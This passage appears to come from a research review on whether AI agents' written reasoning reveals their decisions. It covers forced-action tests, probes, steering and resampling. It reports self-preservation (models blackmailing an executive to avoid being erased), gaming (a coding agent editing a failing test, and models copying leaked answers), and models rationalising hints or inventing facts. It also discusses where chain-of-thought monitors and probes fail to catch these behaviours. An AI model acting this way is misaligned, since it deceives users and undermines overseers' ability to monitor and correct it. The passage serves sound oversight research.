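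$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[\max_a Q(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,a_t)\big]$$

and it splits exactly into two parts, Δ = *R* + *I*:

$$R = \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,a_t)\big]$$

$$I = \mathbb{E}\big[\max_a Q(s,a)\big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,a)\big]$$

*R*, the belief-action gap, is the value the agent loses by not taking the best action given its own belief. *I* is the value it loses because it is unsure which state it is in. In an example the researchers constructed, the agent moves right, which has an expected value of 2.47. Moving up, the best action given its belief, has an expected value of 3.95, so *R* is 1.48. An agent that knew its exact position could expect 5.34, so *I* is 1.39. The total regret is the sum of the two, 2.87.

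Over 3,194 real decisions, the averages were:

| Quantity | Acting without reasoning | Acting after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret, Δ | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap, *R* | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Cost of uncertainty, *I* | 0.214 | 0.314 |

Reasoning brought the agent's moves closer to the best ones given its estimated beliefs and values, even though the estimated beliefs became less precise. If these estimates are right, reasoning improved the agent's use of information more than its ability to find out where it was.

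The estimates are rough. The value model predicted only 29% of unseen moves before reasoning and 45% after it, compared with 25% for guessing. Because the researchers fitted separate value models for the two conditions, the two gaps are not on quite the same scale. The uncertainty may also come from the probes rather than the agent. When the researchers asked the model about neighbouring walls in 15 states, it was right every time, while the probes made mistakes. The most direct evidence of a gap comes from three cases in which the model had chosen to move in a direction it correctly reported was blocked. This evidence doesn't depend on the probes or the value model, but three cases are too few to show how often this happens.

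### When the preference settles

Okcu and colleagues also followed the agent's preference as it reasoned. In 1,276 decisions, they cut the reasoning at up to 80 places, usually 20 tokens apart, and forced a move at each. If *âₖ* is the most probable move at cut *k*, the commitment point is

$$k^{*} = \min\{k : \hat{a}_{k'} = \hat{a}_k \text{ for all } k' \ge k\}$$

The commitment point is the earliest cut in the reasoning after which the agent's preferred move never changes again. The median was 0.49 of the way through, so the agent typically wrote about half of its reasoning after its preference had settled. The average probability of the move it eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the final quarter.

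In 753 decisions, the researchers could also find a sentence in which the agent stated its choice of move. The forced preference settled before that sentence in all but about 0.1% of these decisions. The median lead was 523 tokens, which is long given that the median decision took 1,480 tokens of reasoning. A monitor that reads forced actions might therefore detect the agent's choice well before one that relies on a written conclusion. However, only 37% of decisions reached the commitment point before the agent first mentioned any direction as a possible move, so a CoT monitor would often have seen the agent discussing its options by then.

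A live monitor also can't detect when the agent reaches its commitment point, because the definition depends on what happens later. The preferred move changed six times on average before it settled. Even when the eventual move had a probability above 0.9, there was a 9% chance that the preference would change again. The researchers tried to predict when a good preferred move would give way to a bad one within three sentences. A predictor based on the forced probabilities and the progress of the reasoning scored 0.27 for average precision, where random guessing would score 0.07 and a perfect predictor 1. Adding the model's answers to questions about its surroundings raised the score to 0.33, so the predictor could give useful but unreliable warnings.

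How early a preference settles depends heavily on the task. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made several open models give an answer after every sentence of reasoning. When the models chose one tool from a fixed list, their answer stayed the same from before the first sentence to the last in 87% to 99% of cases. On problems with numerical answers, that happened in only 8% to 31% of cases. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes decode a tool-call decision from activations before the model had written any reasoning. But the coding agent's choice of tool reveals little, because it would use the same file editor to repair the function or to change the test. The difference is in what it writes into the tool call.

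A model that settles on an answer unusually early in its reasoning may be taking a shortcut. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) proposes TRACE, a test that cuts a model's reasoning at increasing lengths, forces an answer each time and records the expected reward. A model that copies an answer accidentally revealed by a problem's ID number can earn a high reward after very little reasoning, even if its chain of thought never mentions the ID. TRACE detected such cheating better than a monitor that read the chain of thought, for both kinds of loophole tested. *Self-Commitment Latency* (2026) needs no reward because it compares each forced answer with the model's own final answer. On 50 pairs of school mathematics problems, this method clearly separated honest reasoning from reasoning with the answer supplied as a hint.

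In the coding example, an overseer could make the agent submit an edit after 10% of its reasoning and run the tests. A pass would be suspicious if the bug normally took a lot of reasoning to find, but not if the bug was easy to find. These methods therefore need a baseline for how much reasoning the honest solution takes. They may also miss a shortcut that the agent discovers late in its reasoning.

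A commitment point shows when an agent reached a decision, but not why. *Drop the Act* (2026) makes this distinction for a slightly different measure, the first point at which a forced answer is correct. Text written after that point may be redundant, but text written before it did not necessarily produce the answer. Researchers have to change the earlier text to find out whether it did.

### What training does to the gap

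In *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether training an agent to reason before it acts makes its actions depend more on its reasoning. They used household tasks, simulated science experiments and function calls. At successive stages of training, they compared the *CoT action*, which the agent takes after reasoning, with the *prompt action*, which it takes when the researchers skip the reasoning.

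Both kinds of action improved during training. CoT actions remained better throughout, but their advantage did not grow, either in complete tasks or when GPT-5.4 judged which of the two actions was better at a single step. The two actions also came to match more often. This is partly inevitable, because two actions that each match the reference action 90% of the time must match each other at least 80% of the time.

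The researchers then replaced the agent's reasoning with a randomly chosen chain that led to a different action. Later versions of the agent were more likely to stick with their prompt action. This could mean that the final action depends less on the reasoning as training goes on, or that the agent has become better at ignoring reasoning that plainly belongs to another task, as a competent agent should.

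Liu and colleagues suggest that long prompts are the cause. An agent's prompt contains its instructions, its history and the latest results, and nearly 80% of the model's attention went to the prompt when it produced an action. Training on the final action may therefore mostly strengthen the direct route from prompt to action. Two results fit this explanation. The match between the two kinds of action did not increase much on medical, science and mathematics questions with short prompts. And when the researchers stopped training on the final action in 30% of examples, later versions no longer became harder to redirect, and performance on unfamiliar tasks improved in most settings tested.

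Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a prompt action is only a behavioural proxy for what the model computes before it reasons. Still, their results give developers a reason to repeat the comparison after each round of training. An agent that at first needed to reason before editing a test might, after more training, make the same edit straight from the prompt. Its chain of thought would then be less informative about why it made the edit.

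### When actions follow the text

Other experiments show that reasoning can have a strong effect on what an agent does. Okcu and colleagues paired the prompt from one grid-world decision with part of the reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different move. When they forced the agent to choose a move, it gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move the transplanted reasoning had originally led to, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move originally chosen for the prompt. This held even when they transplanted only the first tenth of the reasoning.

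The researchers could also change the agent's preference by adding a single sentence stating that its second choice was correct. This always switched the preference to the second choice when the probability of the eventual move was below 0.7. Even when that preference was strong, with a probability above 0.95, the switch occurred in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the preference in about 10% of all cases. Targeted edits to the model's activations had far less effect than the sentence about the second choice.

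Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, ran a cleaner swap with two small Qwen models, replacing their reasoning with an equal number of dots. The agent had to move unlocked log files into an archive without touching locked ones. Occasionally, a background process switched a file's lock and announced which file had changed but not whether it was now locked, so the agent had to work that out from the history. Without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule, compared with about 2% when it reasoned at each step. The dots brought no such benefit, so the improvement came from the content of the reasoning and not the extra computation.

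The researchers made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, then swapped the reasoning written for each. With their original reasoning, the agents never moved the locked file. With reasoning written for the unlocked version, Qwen3-8B moved it in 43 of 114 pairs and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104. Changing the history but keeping the reasoning changed the decision to move the file in at most two pairs. Editing only the sentences about the lock changed one move, so the agents seem to have followed the conclusion or plan in the reasoning rather than the individual facts.

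In the one exception, where the lock had been switched since the agent last saw its value, swapped reasoning still redirected Qwen3-8B but had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B. Even models of similar size from the same developer can differ in how closely they follow their reasoning.

The task probably explains much of the contrast with Liu and colleagues. The locks changed, so the agent had to combine several events before it could act safely, and it did so in its written reasoning. In many of Liu and colleagues' tasks, the prompt already narrowed down the next action. The studies also swapped in different kinds of reasoning, and reasoning from a nearly identical history is much more believable than reasoning from an unrelated task.

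Some models that control robots or vehicles from camera images now write their reasoning before they move. In these models too, correcting the reasoning sometimes improves the actions and sometimes doesn't. Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, built a system that detects reasoning likely to be wrong and steers it towards a correct version. In Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model, the system raised the share of correct reasoning from 76% to 90%. It also cut collisions from 15.3% to 10.7% on the 300 most difficult of 888 simulated drives. In DeepThinkVLA, which controls a robot arm, it raised the accuracy of statements about whether the gripper held an object from 69% to 90%, but the robot's success rate stayed at about 78%.

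The arm often did not do what its reasoning described. Without steering, when the reasoning mentioned grasping or releasing, the gripper moved that way in only 9.0% of cases. It moved the opposite way in 14.9% and hardly moved in the rest. This may exaggerate the mismatch, since the researchers searched for keywords and a robot may mention a grasp before it is close enough to make one. Even so, a CoT monitor would have predicted the gripper's movements poorly.

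Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, found that changing the reasoning had a large effect in the same robot model. Naming a different object in the instruction reduced success on the original task from 97.3% to 11.5%. When they kept the wrong instruction but inserted the reasoning that the model would have written for the right one, success rose to 59.3%, with improvement on all ten tasks. With the correct instruction, naming the wrong object in the reasoning reduced success to 76.5%.

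These findings are compatible. Karnik and colleagues gave the robot correct instructions, so it could identify its goal without reasoning, and deleting the reasoning did not significantly change its success rate. Trinh and colleagues created a situation in which only the reasoning named the right goal. Actions seem to follow the reasoning most closely when it supplies information the agent cannot easily get elsewhere. A developer therefore cannot establish once and for all that an agent follows its reasoning, because this may differ between tasks and even between two statements in the same chain of thought.

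### Which stated reasons matter

Swaps put words into an agent's reasoning that it might never have written, which can distort the result. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) avoided this by letting the model rewrite its own reasoning. They used a fictional scenario in which an AI system that handles a company's email learns that an executive plans to erase it that afternoon and is having an affair. Models sometimes respond with blackmail, and they may write in their reasoning that their own survival comes first. The researchers wanted to know whether that stated reason influenced the decision.

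They collected 20 chains of thought ending in blackmail from each of four open models. For each sentence, they went back to the point just before it and generated 100 new continuations. Comparing what the model did with and without the sentence should reveal its effect. The difficulty is that a model may make the same point again a few lines later, so removing a sentence once does not remove the idea. The researchers therefore kept resampling until the idea stopped coming back, and used only the continuations from which it was completely absent. The importance of a sentence *S* is then

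$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{KL}\big[\,p(\text{outcome} \mid S \text{ absent throughout}) \,\|\, p(\text{outcome} \mid S \text{ present})\,\big]$$

where *D*ₖₗ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the six possible outcomes range from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

Statements about self-preservation had an importance of only about 0.001 to 0.003. For comparison, the coding agent's shift from 0.60 to 0.62 has a divergence of about 0.0008, and its shift from 0.05 to 0.62 has one of about 0.74. These statements were also the easiest to remove, taking one to four attempts to eliminate for good. Sentences that set out a plan, such as threatening to expose the affair, had more influence. A monitor that flagged only statements about self-preservation would have tracked a reason that seems to have made little difference, though it would still have caught some blackmail, because a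 sentence can accompany an action without causing it.

Self-preservation may still have played a part despite this result. A motive could affect the model's internal computation even if removing every mention of it changed nothing. The experiment also used only one scenario. Macar and colleagues present the result as a lack of evidence that the statements mattered.

They also tested sentences meant to discourage blackmail, for example by expressing doubt. Handwritten sentences and sentences borrowed from other chains had little effect on average, because the model often ignored them or soon returned to its plan. Sentences with the same meaning had much larger effects when the model had generated them itself at that point, in some cases eliminating blackmail entirely. Experiments that insert text the model did not generate at that point can therefore understate how much reasoning matters.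 The sentence Okcu and colleagues inserted had a large effect, but they forced the model to move immediately afterwards, so it had no chance to correct itself.

Resampling can trace an influence that the text never mentions. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint favouring a wrong answer, and selected 40 chains of thought that reached that answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the opening sentences of each chain into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had biased many small decisions about what to recall and when to reconsider, so a monitor looking for one dishonest sentence might find nothing wrong with such a chain.

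Resampling takes a lot of computation. A typical grid-world decision in the study by Okcu and colleagues contained about 120 sentences, so analysing one move with 100 continuations per sentence would require about 12,000 continuations. Macar and colleagues consider resampling better suited to later investigation than to live monitoring, although testing only a few important sentences would reduce the computation.

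### What the probabilities leave out

Forcing an agent to act immediately may produce a different action from the one it would have taken if left alone. The instruction puts the model in an unusual position, and a model trained to reason may act strangely without reasoning. In the grid world, the forced move matched the agent's real move in every decision once the reasoning was nearly complete. This is reassuring about forced moves near the end of the reasoning, but no comparable check is possible in the middle, because the agent never acts there on its own.

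Most agents also have far more than four possible actions. A coding agent can write any change to any file, so an overseer has to sort its actions into groups before comparing probabilities. Datta and colleagues counted two search queries as the same if a language model's numerical representations of them were sufficiently similar. That would be risky for code, where changing 366 to 365 barely alters the text but can reverse the result of a test. Sorting edits by which files they touch, or by what happens when the code runs, would be safer. Merging groups can reduce the distance but never increase it. If an overseer puts every file edit in one group, it can't distinguish repairing the function from tampering with the test.

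An overseer who samples an agent's next action 100 times also cannot let it send a real email every time it chooses to. The overseer needs a copy of the environment where the continuations can run safely, and the agent must behave there as it would in the original.

Even a perfect estimate of the distribution would not reveal an action's purpose, since an agent that wants a passing result and one that has found an error in the leap-year test could both have a 62% chance of editing it. The overseer can learn more from the experiment based on Ward and colleagues' definition, in which the tests pass whatever the agent does, by comparing distributions rather than single actions. A fall from 62% to 5% would suggest that the agent was editing the test to get a pass. If the chance stayed near 62%, the overseer would have to look in the agent's reasoning or activations for another reason.

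## Is the decision already present before the model writes its reasoning?

The model computes activations for the whole prompt before the coding agent writes its first word of reasoning. If those activations already show that the agent will edit the leap-year test, an overseer could step in earlier than someone reading the chain of thought, and the reasoning that follows may only justify a decision already made. The commitment points in the previous section came from the model's output probabilities. Researchers also look for decisions in the activations, using probes to read them and steering to change them.

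### Reading a decision with a probe

Suppose a developer wants a probe for test edits and has a thousand coding tasks, each with a failing test. For each task, the developer feeds the prompt to the model and saves one layer's activations for the last token before the reasoning starts. These activations are a list of numbers **x**, with 2,880 entries in gpt-oss-20b. The agent then does the task as usual, and the developer labels the list *y* = 1 if the agent edited the test and *y* = 0 if it repaired the function.

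A linear probe has one weight for each number in the list, plus a constant *b*. It predicts the probability of an edit as

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{x} + b), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The function σ turns the weighted sum into a probability. A sum of 0 gives 50%, and a sum of 1.4 gives about 80%. The developer fits the probe by logistic regression, which means choosing the weights that minimise

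$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[y_i \log \hat{y}_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-\hat{y}_i)\big] + \lambda\|\mathbf{w}\|^2$$

The first part penalises predictions that are confident and wrong. The second part penalises large weights, because a probe with 2,880 weights and only a thousand examples could otherwise memorise the examples. The developer then calculates the AUROC on tasks that were not used to train the probe. Usually the developer tries several layers. The best one must be chosen without using the test cases, because the highest of many scores is partly luck.

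A probe applied before the reasoning starts cannot distinguish between runs from the same prompt. If the developer reruns the agent 100 times from one prompt, the activations at that point are the same every time because random sampling has not started. If the agent edits the test in 40 of those runs, the probe can at best assign every run a 40% chance of an edit. A high AUROC therefore means that the probe can distinguish prompts that usually lead to one action from prompts that usually lead to the other.

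### Changing a decision by steering

To test whether a pattern that predicts an action also influences it, researchers change the pattern and see what the model does. A common method starts by averaging the activations from all the runs that ended in one action, then doing the same for the other action. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages:

$$\mathbf{v} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{+} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{-}$$

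While the model runs, the researchers add a multiple of this vector to its activations at the chosen layer:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\mathbf{v}$$

A positive α pushes the model towards the first action and a negative α towards the second. With α = 1, the size of the push equals the average difference between the two groups. Any large enough push can disrupt a model, so a proper experiment also needs a control vector of similar size that is unrelated to the decision.

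### Tool calls decided before the first word

Esakkiraja and colleagues applied both methods to the choice of whether to call a tool. They used two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, and two sets of test questions. In the first set, When2Call, a model should sometimes call a tool and sometimes answer directly, ask for missing information or decline. The other, drawn from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), mixes simple requests that a tool can handle with requests that no available tool fits.

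Before the first reasoning token, the best probes predicted the model's choice with an AUROC above 0.90 for all four combinations of model and test set, and above 0.95 for three of them. The AUROC then fell to its lowest point about 5% of the way through the reasoning and rose to nearly 1 by the end. The probe's prediction before the reasoning matched its prediction at the end more than 80% of the time, so the early prediction was usually right about the model's final choice.

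The researchers then steered each model on 100 new cases in each direction. With the strongest push they used, the choice changed this often:

| Model and test set | Tool call suppressed | Tool call induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

As a control, the researchers pushed the models along a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task with activations of similar size. This never changed the models' choice, so the effect was specific to the tool-call direction, although one control direction is a small sample.

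These results do not show that the models had decided before reasoning. The researchers calculated the vector from activations before the reasoning, but they added it throughout the prompt and the response, so it could also influence each step of the reasoning. Qwen3-4B was easier to steer when it reasoned than when it answered directly. On When2Call, the strongest steering induced a tool call in 62% of cases with reasoning and 29% without. If the reasoning had only justified a decision already made, it should have made little difference to how easily steering could change that decision.

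### Reasons for an imposed choice

Steering also lets researchers see how a model explains a choice that they know came from outside its reasoning. In one example from Esakkiraja and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool available sets the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B explains that it cannot play music. When steered towards a tool call, it notes the same problem but then argues that the user must want the volume tool, and sets the volume to 100.

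Two language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, sorted the steered responses into six categories. Across both steered models and both test sets, they agreed on the category for 161 of the 215 tool calls that steering induced. In 108 of these, the steered model invented facts, default values or user wishes to support the call. In another 48, it acknowledged an obstacle but dismissed it with a weak argument. Someone reading the reasoning would have found a justification for nearly every call but no mention of the steering that caused it.

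Suppressing a tool call, by contrast, often made the model's reasoning longer and more hesitant, or led it to argue for one action and then the other. In one case, the model was about to search for a hair salon in Pleasanton. After steering, it expressed doubt about whether the city name needed a state, wrote almost three times as much, and finally asked the user for more details. A CoT monitor might notice this wavering, but a confident invention would be harder to spot without checking the facts.

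Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, ran a similar experiment on yes-or-no questions with five small models that had not been trained specifically to reason. Steering made some of them state false premises that supported the new answer, for example that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases the premises stayed true but the conclusion did not follow from them. An AI judge classified a random sample of 200 steered responses, and the largest group, 108, contained both false premises and a conclusion that did not follow. Much of the bad reasoning was therefore incoherent rather than a consistent defence of the imposed answer, and this incoherence grew more common with stronger steering.

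This shows that models can rationalise a choice when researchers force one on them, but not how often they do so on their own.

### Rationalising a hint

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) did not use steering, so their study, *Catching rationalization in the act*, comes closer to ordinary behaviour. They gave three small open models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The hint was an expert's opinion, an earlier answer attributed to the model or a tag in the prompt marking one option as correct. They called a response *motivated* if the model switched to the hinted option, *aligned* if it would have chosen that option anyway and *resistant* if it kept its own answer. They then excluded cases where the chain of thought mentioned the hint.

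An aligned response and a motivated one can look identical, because both argue for the hinted option and end by choosing it. The researchers trained non-linear probes to tell them apart, and these outperformed linear probes here. Before the model had written anything, the probes did about as well as GPT-5-nano did after reading the whole chain of thought. Probes at the end of the reasoning clearly outperformed GPT-5-nano for Qwen and Gemma models, and did so by a smaller margin for a Llama model. In a harder version of the early test, the probes had to distinguish motivated responses from both other kinds, and their AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.82.

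The probes had an advantage in this comparison. They were trained on thousands of labelled examples with the same kinds of hint, while GPT-5-nano is a small model that was given only a short description of how the hint worked. A more capable monitor might close some of the gap.

The early probes may also be detecting something simpler than a plan to rationalise. By definition, the model would not have given a motivated answer without the hint, so a probe could succeed by detecting that the hint conflicts with the answer the model already favours. This would still be useful for monitoring, since it would flag prompts on which an outside influence could change the answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open whether the features their probes use help cause the behaviour.

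An answer that forms early can still be easy to overturn. When Cox and colleagues replaced their models' reasoning with an ellipsis, the models changed at most 20% of their answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, which suggests that the answers were mostly in place already. On one task, spotting anachronisms in sentences about history, probes predicted the models' answers almost perfectly before any reasoning, with AUROCs of at least 0.988. Yet every model changed more than half of its answers on that task when the researchers substituted reasoning that contained a mistake.

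### Decisions that form late

Other experiments find little sign of a decision before the reasoning starts. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) studied Qwen3-8B as an assistant that follows a group conversation and decides whether to speak or stay silent. Before the model reasoned, a probe of its activations predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.664. A simple classifier that saw only the words of the conversation scored 0.631, so using the activations improved the prediction only slightly. After the reasoning, the probe scored 0.976.

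Before the reasoning, the probe could read the kind of situation the assistant was facing, such as a conversation containing a factual error or an undefined concept. A probe identified which of five kinds of gap was present with an average accuracy of 51% before the reasoning and 34% after it, compared with about 29% for probes trained on shuffled labels. Mendi and Bent interpret this as the model first recognising the situation and then using its reasoning to work out what to do about it.

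They also fine-tuned the same model to give its decision immediately. In that version, a probe at the end of the prompt scored 0.997. Since a probe can easily detect an early decision in this model, the low score for the reasoning version is stronger evidence that it hasn't decided by that point.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, found a milder version of the same pattern. They had gpt-oss-20b navigate grid mazes and trained a small decoder to predict its next ten moves from its activations. The decoder predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time before the reasoning and 66.5% after it, compared with 25% for guessing. But it was better at predicting longer sequences before the reasoning, when it got all of the next five moves right in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing.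 A probe's accuracy at reconstructing the maze's map also fell after the reasoning, from about 75% to 60%. Reasoning seems to have replaced a rough picture of the whole route with a more definite choice of the next step. In the same model, Okcu and colleagues found that the mix of activation patterns also shifts around the commitment point.

Resampling gives evidence of late decisions without relying on probes. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) examined agents that come across instructions planted in the material they are reading. The researchers selected situations in which the same agent sometimes followed the planted instruction and sometimes ignored it, then continued the run many times from different points in its reasoning. For Qwen3-14B in a simulated banking task, the text written so far accounted for 30% of the variation in the outcome when the reasoning was 30% complete, 32%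 at the halfway point and 66% at 70%, so part of the decision formed late. Because of this selection, the results don't show how common such situations are, but in these cases the prompt alone cannot have determined the outcome.

### Why probe scores fall in the middle

Several of these studies found that a decision or a hint became harder to read once the reasoning began. Esakkiraja and colleagues saw this drop early in the reasoning. When Mirtaheri and Belkin tried to recover which option the hint had favoured, accuracy in one setting fell from 99% at the start to nearly chance in the middle, then rose to 95% at the end. Mendi and Bent's score stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 until at least three-quarters of the way through the reasoning and rose sharply only at the end.

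These probes read the activations of a single token, but later tokens can still draw on the activations of earlier ones. Information can therefore be missing from the probed token and still affect the answer. For example, there is no particular reason for a token in the middle of a sentence about city names to encode the final decision. The probe results therefore don't show that the model forgot the hint or set its decision aside.

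*Reasoning Theater* tested whether probes could read the eventual answers of two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, at arbitrary points in the reasoning. Linear probes on single tokens performed near chance. Attention probes, which combine activations from all the tokens so far and learn which to weight most heavily, succeeded. Mendi and Bent's flat line may therefore partly reflect the limits of their probe. Their low score before the reasoning is less open to this objection, because the same kind of probe at the same position worked well on the fine-tuned version.

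### Difficulty and model size

Some decisions may be readable before the written reasoning because the model can reach them in a single pass through its layers, while others appear only later because they need more than one pass. This hypothesis builds on the earlier argument that hard tasks push reasoning into text. If it is right, more decisions should appear early in a more capable model, because it can do more in one pass.

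The best evidence for this comes from *Reasoning Theater*, which compares easy and hard questions within the same model. On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, a probe could read DeepSeek-R1's answer from its activations almost at once, while a CoT monitor needed much more of the text to identify it. On GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, the probe and the monitor both started near chance and improved together. The difference between their rates of improvement over the course of the reasoning was 0.417 for the easier questions and 0.012 for the harder ones, where 0 means they improved at the same rate. The contrast was weaker in gpt-oss-120b, at 0.435 and 0.227.

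The results of Cox and colleagues also fit this pattern. Their probes did worst on logical deduction (AUROCs from 0.69 to 0.88), the task on which reasoning improved the models' accuracy most. Deciding whether any available tool suits a request is probably easy for a model, whereas finding a route through a maze takes several steps.

*Reasoning Theater* compared the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, with four smaller models trained on its outputs. On the same recall questions, probes could read the answer at the start of the reasoning most accurately in the full model and least accurately in the smallest, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Accuracy was similar across the other three models, which have 7 to 32 billion. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the smaller models learned to reason by imitating the large one.

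Training may well matter as much as size. Cox and colleagues also applied their method to gpt-oss-20b, which is larger than their other models and trained to reason. Its answers were considerably less readable before the reasoning on three of the four tasks. Mendi and Bent used fine-tuning to move a decision from the end of the reasoning to the end of the prompt, without changing the task or the model's size. The hypothesis therefore needs to be about what a particular model has learned to do in one pass. To test it properly, researchers would have to vary difficulty, size and training separately and use the same probe throughout, because the studies above differ in all of these at once.

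If the hypothesis is right, the coding agent's decision could come early or late depending on the bug. If the agent has learned to edit any failing test, its decision might be readable from the prompt. That would not be possible if it edits the test only after failing to find the bug, because the prompt doesn't show that the search will fail.

### Does the probe read a decision or the prompt?

The activations before the reasoning depend only on the prompt and the model's weights. Any probe of them is therefore in one sense reading the prompt, and the question is whether the model has already turned the prompt into a decision. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) uses a probe on the activations at the last token of the prompt, much like the one by Esakkiraja and colleagues, but it predicts whether a tool is *necessary*. That is a fact about the task, which a model could represent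 without having decided anything. Models usually call tools when they need them, so a probe for one will often work as a probe for the other, and the informative cases are those in which the model makes the wrong choice.

A probe for test edits could make the same mistake. If agents mostly edit tests that look badly written, the probe may learn to detect badly written tests. It would then flag honest agents working on messy projects and miss a dishonest edit to a well-written test.

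One safeguard is to compare the probe with a classifier that sees only the text, as Mendi and Bent did. They also compared conversations only with others of the same type, because in a mixed set a probe can score well by learning which source each conversation came from. Without that precaution, the early decision looked easier to read than it was. But their text classifier only weighs words, so a probe could beat it simply because the model's activations reflect a better understanding of the conversation. A harder test would compare the probe with a capable language model that reads the prompt and predicts the action.

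Probes placed after the reasoning may also just detect what the model has already written. If the coding agent has written that it will change the expected value, its activations will reflect that sentence, and a probe that detects it adds little to a CoT monitor. Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, tested how well a language model could answer multiple-choice questions when given written reasoning. In one setting, it was right 49.9% of the time without the reasoning, 84.2% with it, and 69.6% with all the words of the reasoning in random order. Deleting sentences that stated the answer outright made little difference to how much the reasoning helped. A probe could therefore score well late in the reasoning without detecting any decision beyond what the text contains. This applies to Mendi and Bent's 0.976 and to the 66.5% from Arghal and colleagues,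 so the rise in these scores does not by itself show when the model decided internally.

### Does the pattern control the action?

Even a probe that does read something internal may detect a property that the model's later layers never use, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models. The survey also warns that a sufficiently flexible probe can reach high accuracy by exploiting noise.

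A single probe can pick up both features the model uses and features it doesn't. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and Sinha, 2026) examined a probe that detects whether Gemma 2 9B is processing a true statement, and split the model's activations into many features. Removing features that both the probe and the model used changed up to 27% of the model's outputs. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The researchers had to intervene to find out which features the model used, because the probe's weights alone did not show this.

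Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found that a linear probe could predict whether a small Qwen model's reasoning on mathematics problems would end in a wrong answer, with an AUROC of 0.95. After just the first step of reasoning, the probe scored 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier that saw only the text of that step. Yet the model's average confidence rating for its wrong answers was 4.55 out of 5, almost as high as for its right ones. The signal was apparently not useful for correcting the errors. Steering away from the error direction changed accuracy by between −6 and +4 percentage points in two models, and blending in activations from a correct attempt made accuracy much worse.

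The experiments don't fully support their conclusion that the signal is diagnostic and not causal, because pushing a model away from error cannot supply a solution it has not found, and mixing the activations of two different texts can disrupt a computation whatever the signal does. Still, the result illustrates how a probe can be useful as an alarm even if nobody can use the same pattern to change the outcome.

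Probe accuracy is not a reliable guide to whether activations affect a model's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, the activations for the objects affected the count even though linear probes could barely read the count from them. In the final layer, probes read the count well, but changing those activations had no effect. So if a probe reads the decision poorly before the reasoning starts, that is only weak evidence that the model has no early leaning. An intervention may also fail to change the decision only because the information is stored in several places. Arghal and colleagues could change gpt-oss-20b's moves by replacing activations in all layers at once, but not by replacing them in a single layer at the tokens their probes had read.

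Successful steering with a very large push shows that a direction can control the model's choice, but not that it normally does. In Esakkiraja and colleagues' formula, α = 1 would move the average activation without a tool call to the average with one, but they used values from 4 to 30. At α = 4, only 6% to 16% of Qwen3-4B's choices changed when it was reasoning. Cox and colleagues added their vector at every token after the prompt, including the ones that state the answer, and acknowledge that some of the effect may come from biasing those tokens directly. In gpt-oss-20b, steering had almost no effect even on the anachronism task, where the probe's AUROC exceeded 0.9.

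A convincing case that the coding agent's activations contain a decision to edit the test would require the probe to predict edits in unfamiliar projects better than a capable model that reads the same prompt. Shifting the activation pattern within its natural range would also have to change how often the agent edits the test, without disrupting its other work. If both conditions held, the pattern would count as intent in the strong, causal sense. It would still not reveal the agent's purpose, because the developer labelled the training examples by what the agent did, not why.

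## Can internal readings catch deception and sabotage that the text does not show?

To train a probe for deceptive intent, a developer would need examples labelled with the model's intent, which nobody can observe. Researchers therefore train a probe on something they can check, then test whether it also works where the text shows no sign of deception.

### Falsehoods as a substitute for intent

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) at the safety research organisation FAR.AI trained probes to detect *knowing falsehoods*, statements that a model makes while believing them to be false. The definition depends only on the model's belief, so if a model believed that Sydney was the capital of Australia and told a user it was Canberra, that would be a knowing falsehood even though the answer is correct. The definition excludes misleading statements that the model believes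 to be true, and it doesn't require any wish to deceive.

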